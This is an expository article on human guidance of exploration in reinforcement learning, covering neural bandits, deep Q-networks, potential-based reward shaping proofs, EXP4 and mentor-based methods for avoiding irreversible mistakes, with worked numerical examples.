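# Human guidance of exploration in reinforcement learning, and what can be known about how neural agents use it

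## Exploration, guidance, neural bandits and deep Q-networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting what it does next. The agent isn't told the correct action for each situation, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Most of these attempts fail. People can reduce the waste by giving the agent guidance, which is any information from a person, or from a stand-in for one, that changes what the agent tries while it learns. The source of the guidance is the adviser, and an agent that learns with guidance is a guided agent. Because people are slow and expensive to hire for a million trials, many experiments use a simulated adviser, a program whose accuracy the experimenter sets.

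The idea of people guiding a machine's learning is about as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine might be taught the way a child is, and to the "Advice Taker", a program John McCarthy described in 1959 that was meant to learn by being told. Researchers still use the terms inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" only for signals that a teacher can send without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations, and they divide it into guidance (about future actions) and feedback (about past actions). Other researchers count demonstrations as advice too. Guidance in the broad sense covers instructions, feedback, demonstrations and takeovers, in which a person temporarily takes control and the agent then learns from the resulting data.

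### A small grid world

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor of three by three squares and has to reach the top-right corner. The state is the square it stands on, and the actions are the moves up, down, left and right. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) gives the usual reward for such worlds as minus 1 for each time step and plus 1 for the goal. Here, the move that reaches the goal gets a reward of plus 1, and every other move gets minus 1.

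One run from start to goal is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The shortest route takes four moves, so without discounting its return is $-1-1-1+1=-2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is $-1-0.9-0.81+0.729=-1.981$.

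A policy is the rule, or table of probabilities, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Go up if you can, otherwise go right" is one of several best policies here. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start. A robot that wanders for six moves collects $-4$ where $-2$ was possible, so its regret is 2. If it does this for ten episodes before finding a short route, its total regret is 20. A score taken after training would not include this loss, so regret is more informative when mistakes during learning cause damage, such as a broken gripper.

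Many agents learn a policy indirectly, by estimating action values. The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest return that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it obeys the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

On the grid, one can work this out by hand, starting at the goal and going backwards. The final correct move is worth 1. The move before it is worth $-1+0.9\times 1=-0.1$, the one before that is worth $-1+0.9\times(-0.1)=-1.09$, and the first is worth $-1.981$, which matches the return above.

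An agent that does not know the floor plan has to find these numbers from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, nudges the current estimate towards a target made of the reward just received and the best estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the robot steps onto the goal, the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The estimate one square further back can reflect this only on a later visit. The goal's reward spreads backwards through the estimates one square at a time, and only after the robot has reached the goal once.

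### Why random exploration fails

This hardly matters on nine squares, because even a robot that moves at random soon reaches the goal. Random exploration means choosing actions by chance, regardless of what the agent might learn or lose, and it becomes impractical when success takes a long run of correct choices. Suppose an agent faces a chain of 20 two-way choices, where one option at each point is right, any error sends it back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. A random agent reaches the reward with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. Until then, Q-learning has no nonzero reward to learn from.

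If an adviser fixes 10 of the 20 choices, the agent still has to guess the other 10, and it succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. At one episode per second, the average wait for the first success drops from twelve days to 17 minutes. Each choice the adviser fixes doubles the chance of success, so the adviser can help a great deal without knowing the whole solution.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of bad guidance. Suppose each of the ten instructions is right with probability 0.9. If the adviser's errors are drawn anew in each episode, all ten instructions are right about 35% of the time, and the agent succeeds about once in 2,937 episodes, or about 357 times as often as by chance. If the adviser instead repeats the same instructions in every episode and the agent must follow them, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, in which case the agent never succeeds. A simulated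 adviser "with 90% accuracy" could be either kind.

The chain is highly simplified, but researchers do use similar ones. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested agents on chains of $N$ states, with $N+9$ steps to an episode, and counted a chain as learned once the agent had completed one hundred episodes with the best possible reward. They give a conservative lower bound of $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on the expected learning time of any agent that does not direct its exploration over several steps. At $N=22$ the bound is 2,147 episodes, more than the 2,000 they allowed each run. Of the agents they tested, only their own handled long chains well.

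Many Atari video games, a common test bed, are less like the chain. Osband and colleagues point out that these games give small rewards that always mark part of the best policy, and they suspect that this explains much of random exploration's success there. Other Atari games are closer to the chain. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, chose Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because their rewards are so sparse that the usual exploration strategies struggle to find a successful policy. Guidance should help most in games like these, and much less in games that give rewards every few seconds.

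### Three ways to choose what to try

The simplest strategy in common use is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. Designers usually start $\varepsilon$ high and lower it. This takes little computation and is easy to combine with any estimator, but the random moves don't depend on how often the agent has tried each action. They also lower the performance of an agent that has already learned the best actions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two options, a random move picks the wrong one 5% of the time, so an agent that has learned the 20-step chain perfectly still finishes only $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, of its episodes.

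Upper confidence bounds direct exploration to options the agent has little data on. The agent adds to each option's estimated reward a bonus that shrinks as it gathers experience with that option, then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and option B 0.5 over 4 tries, and let the bonus be one divided by the square root of the number of tries. A scores $0.6+0.1=0.7$ and B scores $0.5+0.5=1.0$, so the agent tries B. If B is worse, further tries shrink its bonus until the agent goes back to A.

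Thompson sampling achieves a similar result through random sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's reward, draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high draw. In tasks with many steps, the agent has to keep acting on the same draw. Osband and colleagues' agent picks one of ten differently trained value estimates at the start of an episode and follows that hypothesis to the end. If it draws again at every step, the hypotheses interfere with each other and most of the benefit is lost.

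### Neural bandits

Both of these strategies come from the study of bandits, tasks in which every choice stands alone: the agent picks an option, collects a reward and faces a fresh choice, with no later state to worry about. In a contextual bandit each option comes with a list of numbers that describe it, its features. A news site choosing which of ten articles to show a reader is the textbook case. Over $T$ rounds the regret is

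$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{t,a_t^*}-r_{t,a_t}\big)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the option chosen in round $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the one with the highest expected reward. A neural bandit predicts each option's reward with a neural network, which lets it pick up relations that a weighted sum of the features would miss.

The difficulty is the bonus. Counting tries is no use when hardly any article appears twice, so the agent needs some measure of how much its past choices bear on an option that it has never seen. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, take that measure from the network's gradient, the list of numbers that gives how much the prediction would change if one moved each of the network's weights slightly. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, scores option $a$ in round $t$ as

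$$U_{t,a}=f(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})+\beta_{t-1}\sqrt{\frac{g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})^{\top}Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})}{m}}$$

and picks the option with the highest score. The first term is the predicted reward: $x_{t,a}$ are the option's features and $\theta_{t-1}$ the network's current weights. The second is the bonus, in which $g$ is the gradient, $m$ the width of the network and $\beta_{t-1}$ a scaling factor. (Zhou and colleagues write it as $\gamma$, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The matrix $Z$ serves as the memory. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and after each choice the algorithm adds $gg^{\top}/m$ for the chosen option. Then it retrains the network on all the rewards so far, with a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values.

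Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight, the gradient is always 1, the width is 1, $Z$ starts at 1 and $\beta$ is fixed. The bonus begins at $\beta$. After three choices $Z$ is 4 and the bonus is $\beta/2$; after 99 choices the bonus is $\beta/10$. So with one weight, $Z$ is just a count of tries. With thousands of weights, $Z$ keeps such a count for every direction in which the gradient can point. Even a new article gets a small bonus if it moves the same weights as articles already shown, but an article that moves quite different weights keeps nearly all of its bonus.

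*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same quantity, computed from the gradient, as the variance of a random draw. The agent draws each option's reward from a bell curve with this variance, centred on the network's prediction, and takes the option with the highest draw. Both algorithms have proofs that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, under assumptions that include extremely wide networks.

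An adviser can still help a neural bandit that directs its own exploration, because the bandit's exploration bonus measures only unfamiliarity. A bandit that chooses between drug doses can rate an untested dose that would cure and an untested dose that would kill as equally attractive, and it finds out which is which by trying them. A pharmacist can rule out the lethal dose before anyone takes it.

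### Deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the counterpart of the neural bandit for tasks with many steps. It is a neural network that estimates the future return of each action in a state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it on seven Atari games. The network took the last four screens as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had one output for each valid action. It outperformed all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

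A table of values is hopeless when the states are screen images, because the agent almost never sees the same one twice. The DQN therefore changes the network's weights $\theta$ so that the estimate for the action just taken moves towards a target $y$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta),\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

This is the Q-learning update with a network in place of the table. When the episode ends, $y$ is the last reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ spreads the correction over the weights, so the estimates for similar screens change too.

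Such training is unstable if the agent uses each screen once and in order. Two techniques make it more stable. The first is the replay buffer, in which the agent stores every transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and then trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and sampled 32 transitions at a time. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar frames, and each stored transition can be used in many updates. Sampling this way also dampens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. An agent that currently prefers to move left gathers data mostly from the left side of the screen, and if it starts to prefer moving right, its data comes mostly from the right side.

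The second device is the target network, a copy of the weights, written $\theta^-$ above, that the agent uses to compute $y$. The algorithm refreshes this copy only periodically. Without the copy, every update to the weights would also shift the target. The procedure Mnih and colleagues published in 2013 computed the target from the current weights, while the later DQN that Osband and colleagues describe uses the separate copy.

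The most useful property of this update for guidance is that it does not depend on who chose the action. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of acting greedily while the agent behaves in some other way. A transition that a person produced with a joystick is therefore as good as one the agent produced itself, and it stays in the buffer, shaping the weights, long after the person has stopped guiding the agent. However, the maximum in the target runs over all actions, including those the adviser always avoids. If the adviser always steers the agent away from a cliff, for example, the agent has no data on what happens when it goes over the edge. The network must extrapolate the values of such actions, and if its estimates are too high, the error spreads to the estimates for the preceding states.

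### Where guidance can enter

An adviser's information can enter the learning system in six separate places: the reward, value estimate, policy, permitted actions, training data and input features.

- Reward shaping adds the guidance to the reward, so that the agent learns from $R+F$, where $R$ is the task's own reward and $F$ the adviser's contribution. A person watching the grid world might press a button worth 0.5 after each good move.
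- An adviser's preferences can also form a second set of action values that the agent adds to its own estimates. In a method from *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent learns one value function from the task and another from the advice, and the weight on the advice falls to zero before training ends.
- Policy shaping combines the guidance directly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. If the agent gives "up" 0.2 and "right" 0.8 while the adviser gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying and rescaling puts "up" at 0.69.
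- Action restriction removes actions from the set that the agent may try in a state. The adviser who fixed ten choices in the chain did exactly this.
- Guidance can change the training data, by deciding where episodes begin or whose actions go into the buffer. Hosu and Rebedea started their agent's episodes from points that people had reached in play, which put it within range of rewards it would hardly have met from the opening screen.
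- The advice can become one more input feature of the network. A neural bandit might receive an extra number for each option, 1 if the adviser recommends it and 0 if not.

Researchers classify methods of human guidance in different ways. Najar and Chetouani's scheme, as restated in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has four categories, which are reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing, in which the advice acts on the policy's output. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also use four categories, but one of theirs is the exploration process. They include in it methods that delete an action once a person has labelled it "bad", because deletion biases the agent's action selection without changing its policy. Others count those methods as policy shaping. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses "policy shaping"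 for both the whole family of methods and one of its members. Classifying a method by what it changes is therefore safer than relying on the name its inventors gave it.

Real systems often apply guidance in several of these places at once. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a robot learning system in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The system stores the corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer. The takeover changes which action the robot carries out, where it collects data next, and what it later trains on. If the robot improves, finding out which of these changes caused the improvement takes further experiments.

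How guidance can go wrong also depends on where it enters. If the button in the grid world had been worth 3 instead of 0.5, and the person had pressed it whenever the robot moved closer to the goal, the robot could have earned more reward by repeatedly stepping forward for 2 and back for minus 1 than by reaching the goal. Theorists have worked out which forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged, though *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a published guarantee of this kind that later work overturned. A wrong action restriction can make success impossible, as in the chain. With an input feature, the danger is milder but harder to notice, because the network may ignore the extra number or use it in a way the adviser didn't intend.

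### Three questions about a guided agent

In a larger grid of ten by ten squares, some squares are wet. Wet squares are blue, and stepping on one reduces the robot's reward by 10. An adviser steers the robot away whenever it stands next to one. After training, the guided robot does better than a robot that learned alone. The claim that it has learned what the adviser taught combines three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

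To test whether guidance raised the return, one trains the same agent with and without the adviser and compares the rewards, preferably with the adviser silent during the test. The training must be repeated several times because chance plays a large part. A higher return does not prove that the content of the advice mattered. Almost any instruction that kept the robot walking in one direction, instead of jittering around its starting square, might have brought it to the goal sooner.

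Advice conformance is the degree to which an agent follows its adviser's advice. Counting how often the two agree does not measure it, because an agent choosing at random between two options matches the advice half the time, and a competent agent agrees with a competent adviser simply because both are right. A better test is to change the advice and check whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Under action restriction, even this test is uninformative while the restriction holds, because the agent cannot disobey. Conformance also differs from merit, since an agent with a poor adviser should score high on return and low on conformance. In *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022) want an agent to show its adviser how much of the advice it used and which parts it had to reject for the sake of the task.

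An agent's reading of guidance is the rule it takes from the advice, which links features of a situation to behaviour. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, hold that explanations during training should show people what effect their guidance has had on the model. The wet floor shows why someone might want to know this. Suppose the adviser meant "keep off blue", but the blue squares happened to lie along the left wall in every training episode. A network could equally well have learned "keep away from the left wall". The two rules would give the same moves on every floor the robot had seen, and therefore the same return and the same conformance. If the wet squares were then moved to the middle of the room and the adviser was no longer there, a robot with the second rule would walk straight into them.

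## What mathematical proofs say about guided exploration

A real experiment produced behaviour like that of the grid-world robot, which steps back and forth to collect its bonuses. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

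### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The adviser gives every state a score, its potential $\Phi(s)$. On each move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A move to a state with a much higher potential earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

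$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change that amount, since it doesn't choose where it starts.

A corridor has three states: the start A, the middle B and the goal G. The agent can reach G only through B, but the adviser wrongly believes that B is dangerous and gives it a potential of $-5$. A and G have potential 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Stepping from A to B earns a bonus of $0.9\times(-5)-0=-4.5$. Stepping from B to G earns $0.9\times0-(-5)=5$, which is worth 4.5 after one step of discounting, so the total is zero. If the agent turns back once and walks A, B, A, B, G, the discounted bonuses are $-4.5$, $4.5$, $-3.645$ and $3.645$, which also add up to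 zero. If the adviser had given B a potential of $+5$ instead, every bonus would change sign and both totals would still be zero.

The proof for optimal policies, as Klassen sets it out, takes two lines. Start from the Bellman equation for the original task, subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

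Therefore $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ satisfies the Bellman equation of the task with the extra reward, so it is the optimal value function of that task. In each state, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action, so the best action stays the best. The values of every other policy shift by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the adviser doesn't know how actions move the agent from state to state, no other form of added reward is safe in every task. Within one particular task, other changes are also harmless, such as doubling every reward, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

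Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every final state, including the state where the programmer cuts off an overlong training episode. This condition is easy to break in practice. If the programmer stops the corridor episode at B and leaves B's potential at $+5$, the agent keeps an extra reward of 4.5 that no later step subtracts.

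Suppose that one agent learns with an expert's potentials, a second with random ones and a third with potentials from someone who wants it to fail. If all three train until they find an optimal policy, they earn the same return on the task, so the advice has no effect on their final scores. If this kind of guidance matters, it must do so earlier, by changing how fast the agent learns and how much return it loses while learning. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach an optimal policy, and a deep Q-network trained for a limited time may well not.

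### Advice as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the bonuses, while the other receives none but has $\Phi(s)$ added by the programmer to all its starting estimates for each state $s$. The paper shows that, given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates.

To see why, suppose moves in the corridor have the usual reward of $-1$, with plus 1 for reaching the goal, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first agent starts with all estimates at zero. When it steps from A to B, it gets $-1$ from the task and $-4.5$ from the adviser, so its error is $-5.5$ and its estimate drops to $-2.75$. The second agent starts with estimates of $-5$ for the moves at B. On the same step, it gets $-1$ from the task and adds the discounted estimate for B, $0.9\times(-5)=-4.5$, so its error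 is also $-5.5$. Wiewiora's proof extends this comparison to every later step by induction. The two agents' estimates for a state always differ by $\Phi(s)$, whatever the action, so both agents choose each action with the same probability under greedy or epsilon-greedy selection.

Potential-based advice thus amounts to a first guess at the values, which experience corrects. Correcting a wrong guess takes time. Suppose the agent in the corridor has walked through B to the goal once, and its only other option at A is to bump into the wall for a reward of $-1$. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it bumps into the wall seven times before its estimate for doing so falls below $-2.75$ and it tries B again.

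Although the two agents behave alike throughout training, only the first agent's final table retains the adviser's potentials. It contains $Q^*-\Phi$, so someone who knows the true values could recover the potentials by subtraction. The second agent's final table contains only $Q^*$, which does not depend on the potentials.

Even perfect advice can fail to speed up learning. The best conceivable potential is the true optimal value of each state, because every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko tried this on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. With starting estimates of $-1$ or $+1$, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With starting estimates of zero, it converged quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle. Starting at 0.01 fixed that too. If the estimates start too low, the first mediocre action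 the agent tries looks good by comparison, and the agent sticks with it. If they start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent has to try them all.

Discounting can also turn an adviser's encouragement into a penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$, if an adviser rates one state at 100 and the next at 101 to encourage the move, the bonus is $0.99\times101-100=-0.01$. As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko shift all the nonterminal potentials by a constant that depends on the task's reward and the starting estimates. This corrects the mismatch with the starting estimates but can distort the incentive on moves that end the episode. They also show that no smooth potential gets the sign right for every small change. The invariance theorem holds in all these cases, but it has no bearing on whether the adviser is useful.

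### The dispute over arbitrary advice

People rarely think in potentials, which describe states; they give advice about actions, such as "turn right here". *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how such advice can be lost when it is turned into a potential. In its example, an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted bonus for taking it is $1-1=0$.

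They proposed that the agent learn the potentials itself. The expert supplies any reward $R^{\dagger}(s,a)$, such as +1 for every move right or down. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negated advice, $-R^{\dagger}$, and uses its current estimates of $\Phi$ as the potentials. Once $\Phi$ has converged, it satisfies $\Phi(s,a)=-R^{\dagger}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]$, so the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$ equals the expert's reward $R^{\dagger}(s,a)$ on average. In their proof, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, where $\Phi_0$ is the starting estimate. Setting $\Phi_0$ to zero therefore seemed to guarantee that the advice could not change the optimal policy.

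In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails. An agent in state $s$ at time $t$ adds up bonuses from time $t$ onwards, which leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, where $\Phi_t$ is the estimate at time $t$. The formula with $\Phi_0$ holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. Because $\Phi_t$ differs between actions, the remainder can change which action is best.

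The same conclusion follows more directly. If the bonus equals $R^{\dagger}$ on average, then an agent whose potentials have settled learns from $R+R^{\dagger}$, which is the same unprotected scheme that sent the bicycle round in circles. So no method of converting arbitrary advice into potentials can both deliver the advice in full and preserve every optimal policy.

The original experiments, which used good advice, hadn't exposed this. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran agents for 100 episodes on a 20-by-20 grid and found that the agent with the plain added reward got worse over time, while their own agent learned faster than one without advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, where the expert gave a reward of +1 for moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, and more random exploration didn't help.

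They then corrected the method by having the agent add $\Phi_t$ back when it chooses an action. This restored the guarantee, but with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without any. The slowdown comes from a time lag. Constant praise keeps pushing $\Phi$ further below zero, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the earlier values that shaped its reward, and the praised actions rank below the others.

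Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, is the method with separate values for task and advice and a fading weight on the advice. It leaves the reward alone. With $\Phi$ learned from the negated advice as before, a greedy agent takes the action with the highest

$$Q_t(s,a)-\xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner apart from its unusual earlier training, and whatever convergence guarantee the underlying algorithm has applies again. This argument is much simpler than cancelling potentials, but I think the reason it is simple also limits its worth: any advice is harmless in the long run if the agent eventually stops using it.

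In the two-by-two grid, Behboudian and colleagues set $C$ to 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good, so they used knowledge of the adviser's quality that the agent did not have. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) identify this as the method's weakness and let a bandit algorithm decide during training whether to follow the advice.

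### Competing with the best adviser

Bandit theory has an older method for finding out which advice to trust while the agent learns. EXP4, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, takes advice from $N$ advisers, each of whom assigns probabilities to the $K$ options in every round. The agent keeps a weight for each adviser, averages their probabilities by weight and draws an option from the result. It observes only that option's loss, a number between 0 and 1, and divides it by the probability with which it drew the option, so that its loss estimates are correct on average even for options it rarely draws. It then multiplies this estimate by the probability each adviser gave the option, which yields that adviser's estimated loss $\hat{\ell}$. The adviser's weight is multiplied by $e^{-\eta \hat{\ell}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

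In the standard analysis, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,TK}{2}$$

The first term is the regret from having to find out which adviser is best, and the second is the regret from reacting to noisy estimates. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(TK)}$ makes the two equal, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$. With 100 advisers, 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 960, or just under 0.1 per round. With 10,000 advisers, the bound is about 1,357, only 41% higher, though the computation grows in proportion to the number of advisers.

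Regret here compares the agent with the single adviser it would have done best to follow in every round, not with the best option in each round. If the best of the 100 advisers is right 6,000 times out of 10,000, the agent can expect to be right at least about 5,040 times. If the best is right only 2,000 times, the guarantee is about 1,040. With one adviser, $\ln N$ is zero and so is the bound, because the agent simply copies that adviser. A designer who distrusts the advisers can add $K$ artificial ones, one for each option, that always recommend that option. The agent is then also compared with the best fixed choice.

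### Asking before irreversible harm

A bound of 960 lost rewards is acceptable on a news site but worthless for a robot that a single mistake can destroy. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which no algorithm can reliably avoid such a mistake. In one world, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 every time, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two worlds. Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the world resets after each episode.

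Kosoy's agent can delegate, letting an adviser pick the action while the agent watches. She makes two weak assumptions about the adviser. The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. Even someone who chooses at random meets both assumptions in a bandit without traps, so an agent that always delegates may do poorly. The agent also needs a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, each describing both the world and the adviser's habits. It samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it for a while, but delegates whenever that policy calls for an action that the adviser would never take under at least one hypothesis the agent has not ruled out.

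The agent cares about roughly the next $1/\alpha$ steps, where $\alpha = 1-\gamma$. Regret grows as $\alpha^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $\alpha^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10, but the constants multiplying them are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Kosoy's full formula does not get below the worst possible regret until the horizon exceeds 32 million steps, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. The result shows that a few questions can be enough in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how many a real robot would need.

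In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let the agent consider a countably infinite set of world-models instead of a finite list, and these models can depend on the entire past. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose it gives four models probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. A risky plan is worth 0.9 in the first two and nothing in the third, while a cautious plan is worth 0.5 in all of them. With $\beta=0.8$, the agent keeps the first two models and chooses the risky plan. Raising $\beta$ to 0.95 makes it keep the third model as well, so it chooses the cautious plan because the risky one could now be worth nothing.

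Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor choose the action if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. They also prove that, for a suitable class of events and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will very probably never cause an event that has never happened before, although the mentor still might.

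These proofs require that the models the agent considers include the true world and the true mentor, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. Computing the agent's beliefs is intractable in general. Even if the probability of asking tends to zero, the expected number of questions can grow without limit, as it would if the probability fell as one over the number of steps.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to let the mentor act instead of only watching the agent for danger. A mentor may never get into a complicated disaster when acting, yet fail to recognise a sequence of actions that is leading the agent into one.

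In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff of each round as the chance of getting through it without catastrophe, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that in general any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the standard online setting, where mistakes are harmless. For such classes, their algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero as the time horizon grows.

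All three results depend on the mentor. Kosoy's mentor must avoid every trap, Cohen and Hutter's mentor sets the standard that the agent is sure to reach, and Plaut and colleagues' mentor must be predictable enough to learn from. None of the proofs covers a tired person who occasionally presses the wrong button, unless its assumptions allow for that error.

### What the NeuralUCB bound assumes

The square-root regret bound for NeuralUCB, the neural bandit with the gradient-based bonus, involves no mentor. Zhou and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ loosely measures how many directions the options differ in, as the network represents them. The true reward function can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The options' feature vectors must have length 1, and no two can be parallel.

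The demanding assumption concerns the width $m$, the number of units in each hidden layer, which must grow at least as fast as $T^7$. For 10,000 rounds, $T^7$ is $10^{28}$. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a width of 20 for 10,000 rounds and a width of 100 for 15,000 rounds of real data. They remark that the width requirement is probably stricter than necessary. Still, the networks people use in practice are far too narrow for the theorem to apply, so the good results in those experiments are empirical evidence, separate from the proof.

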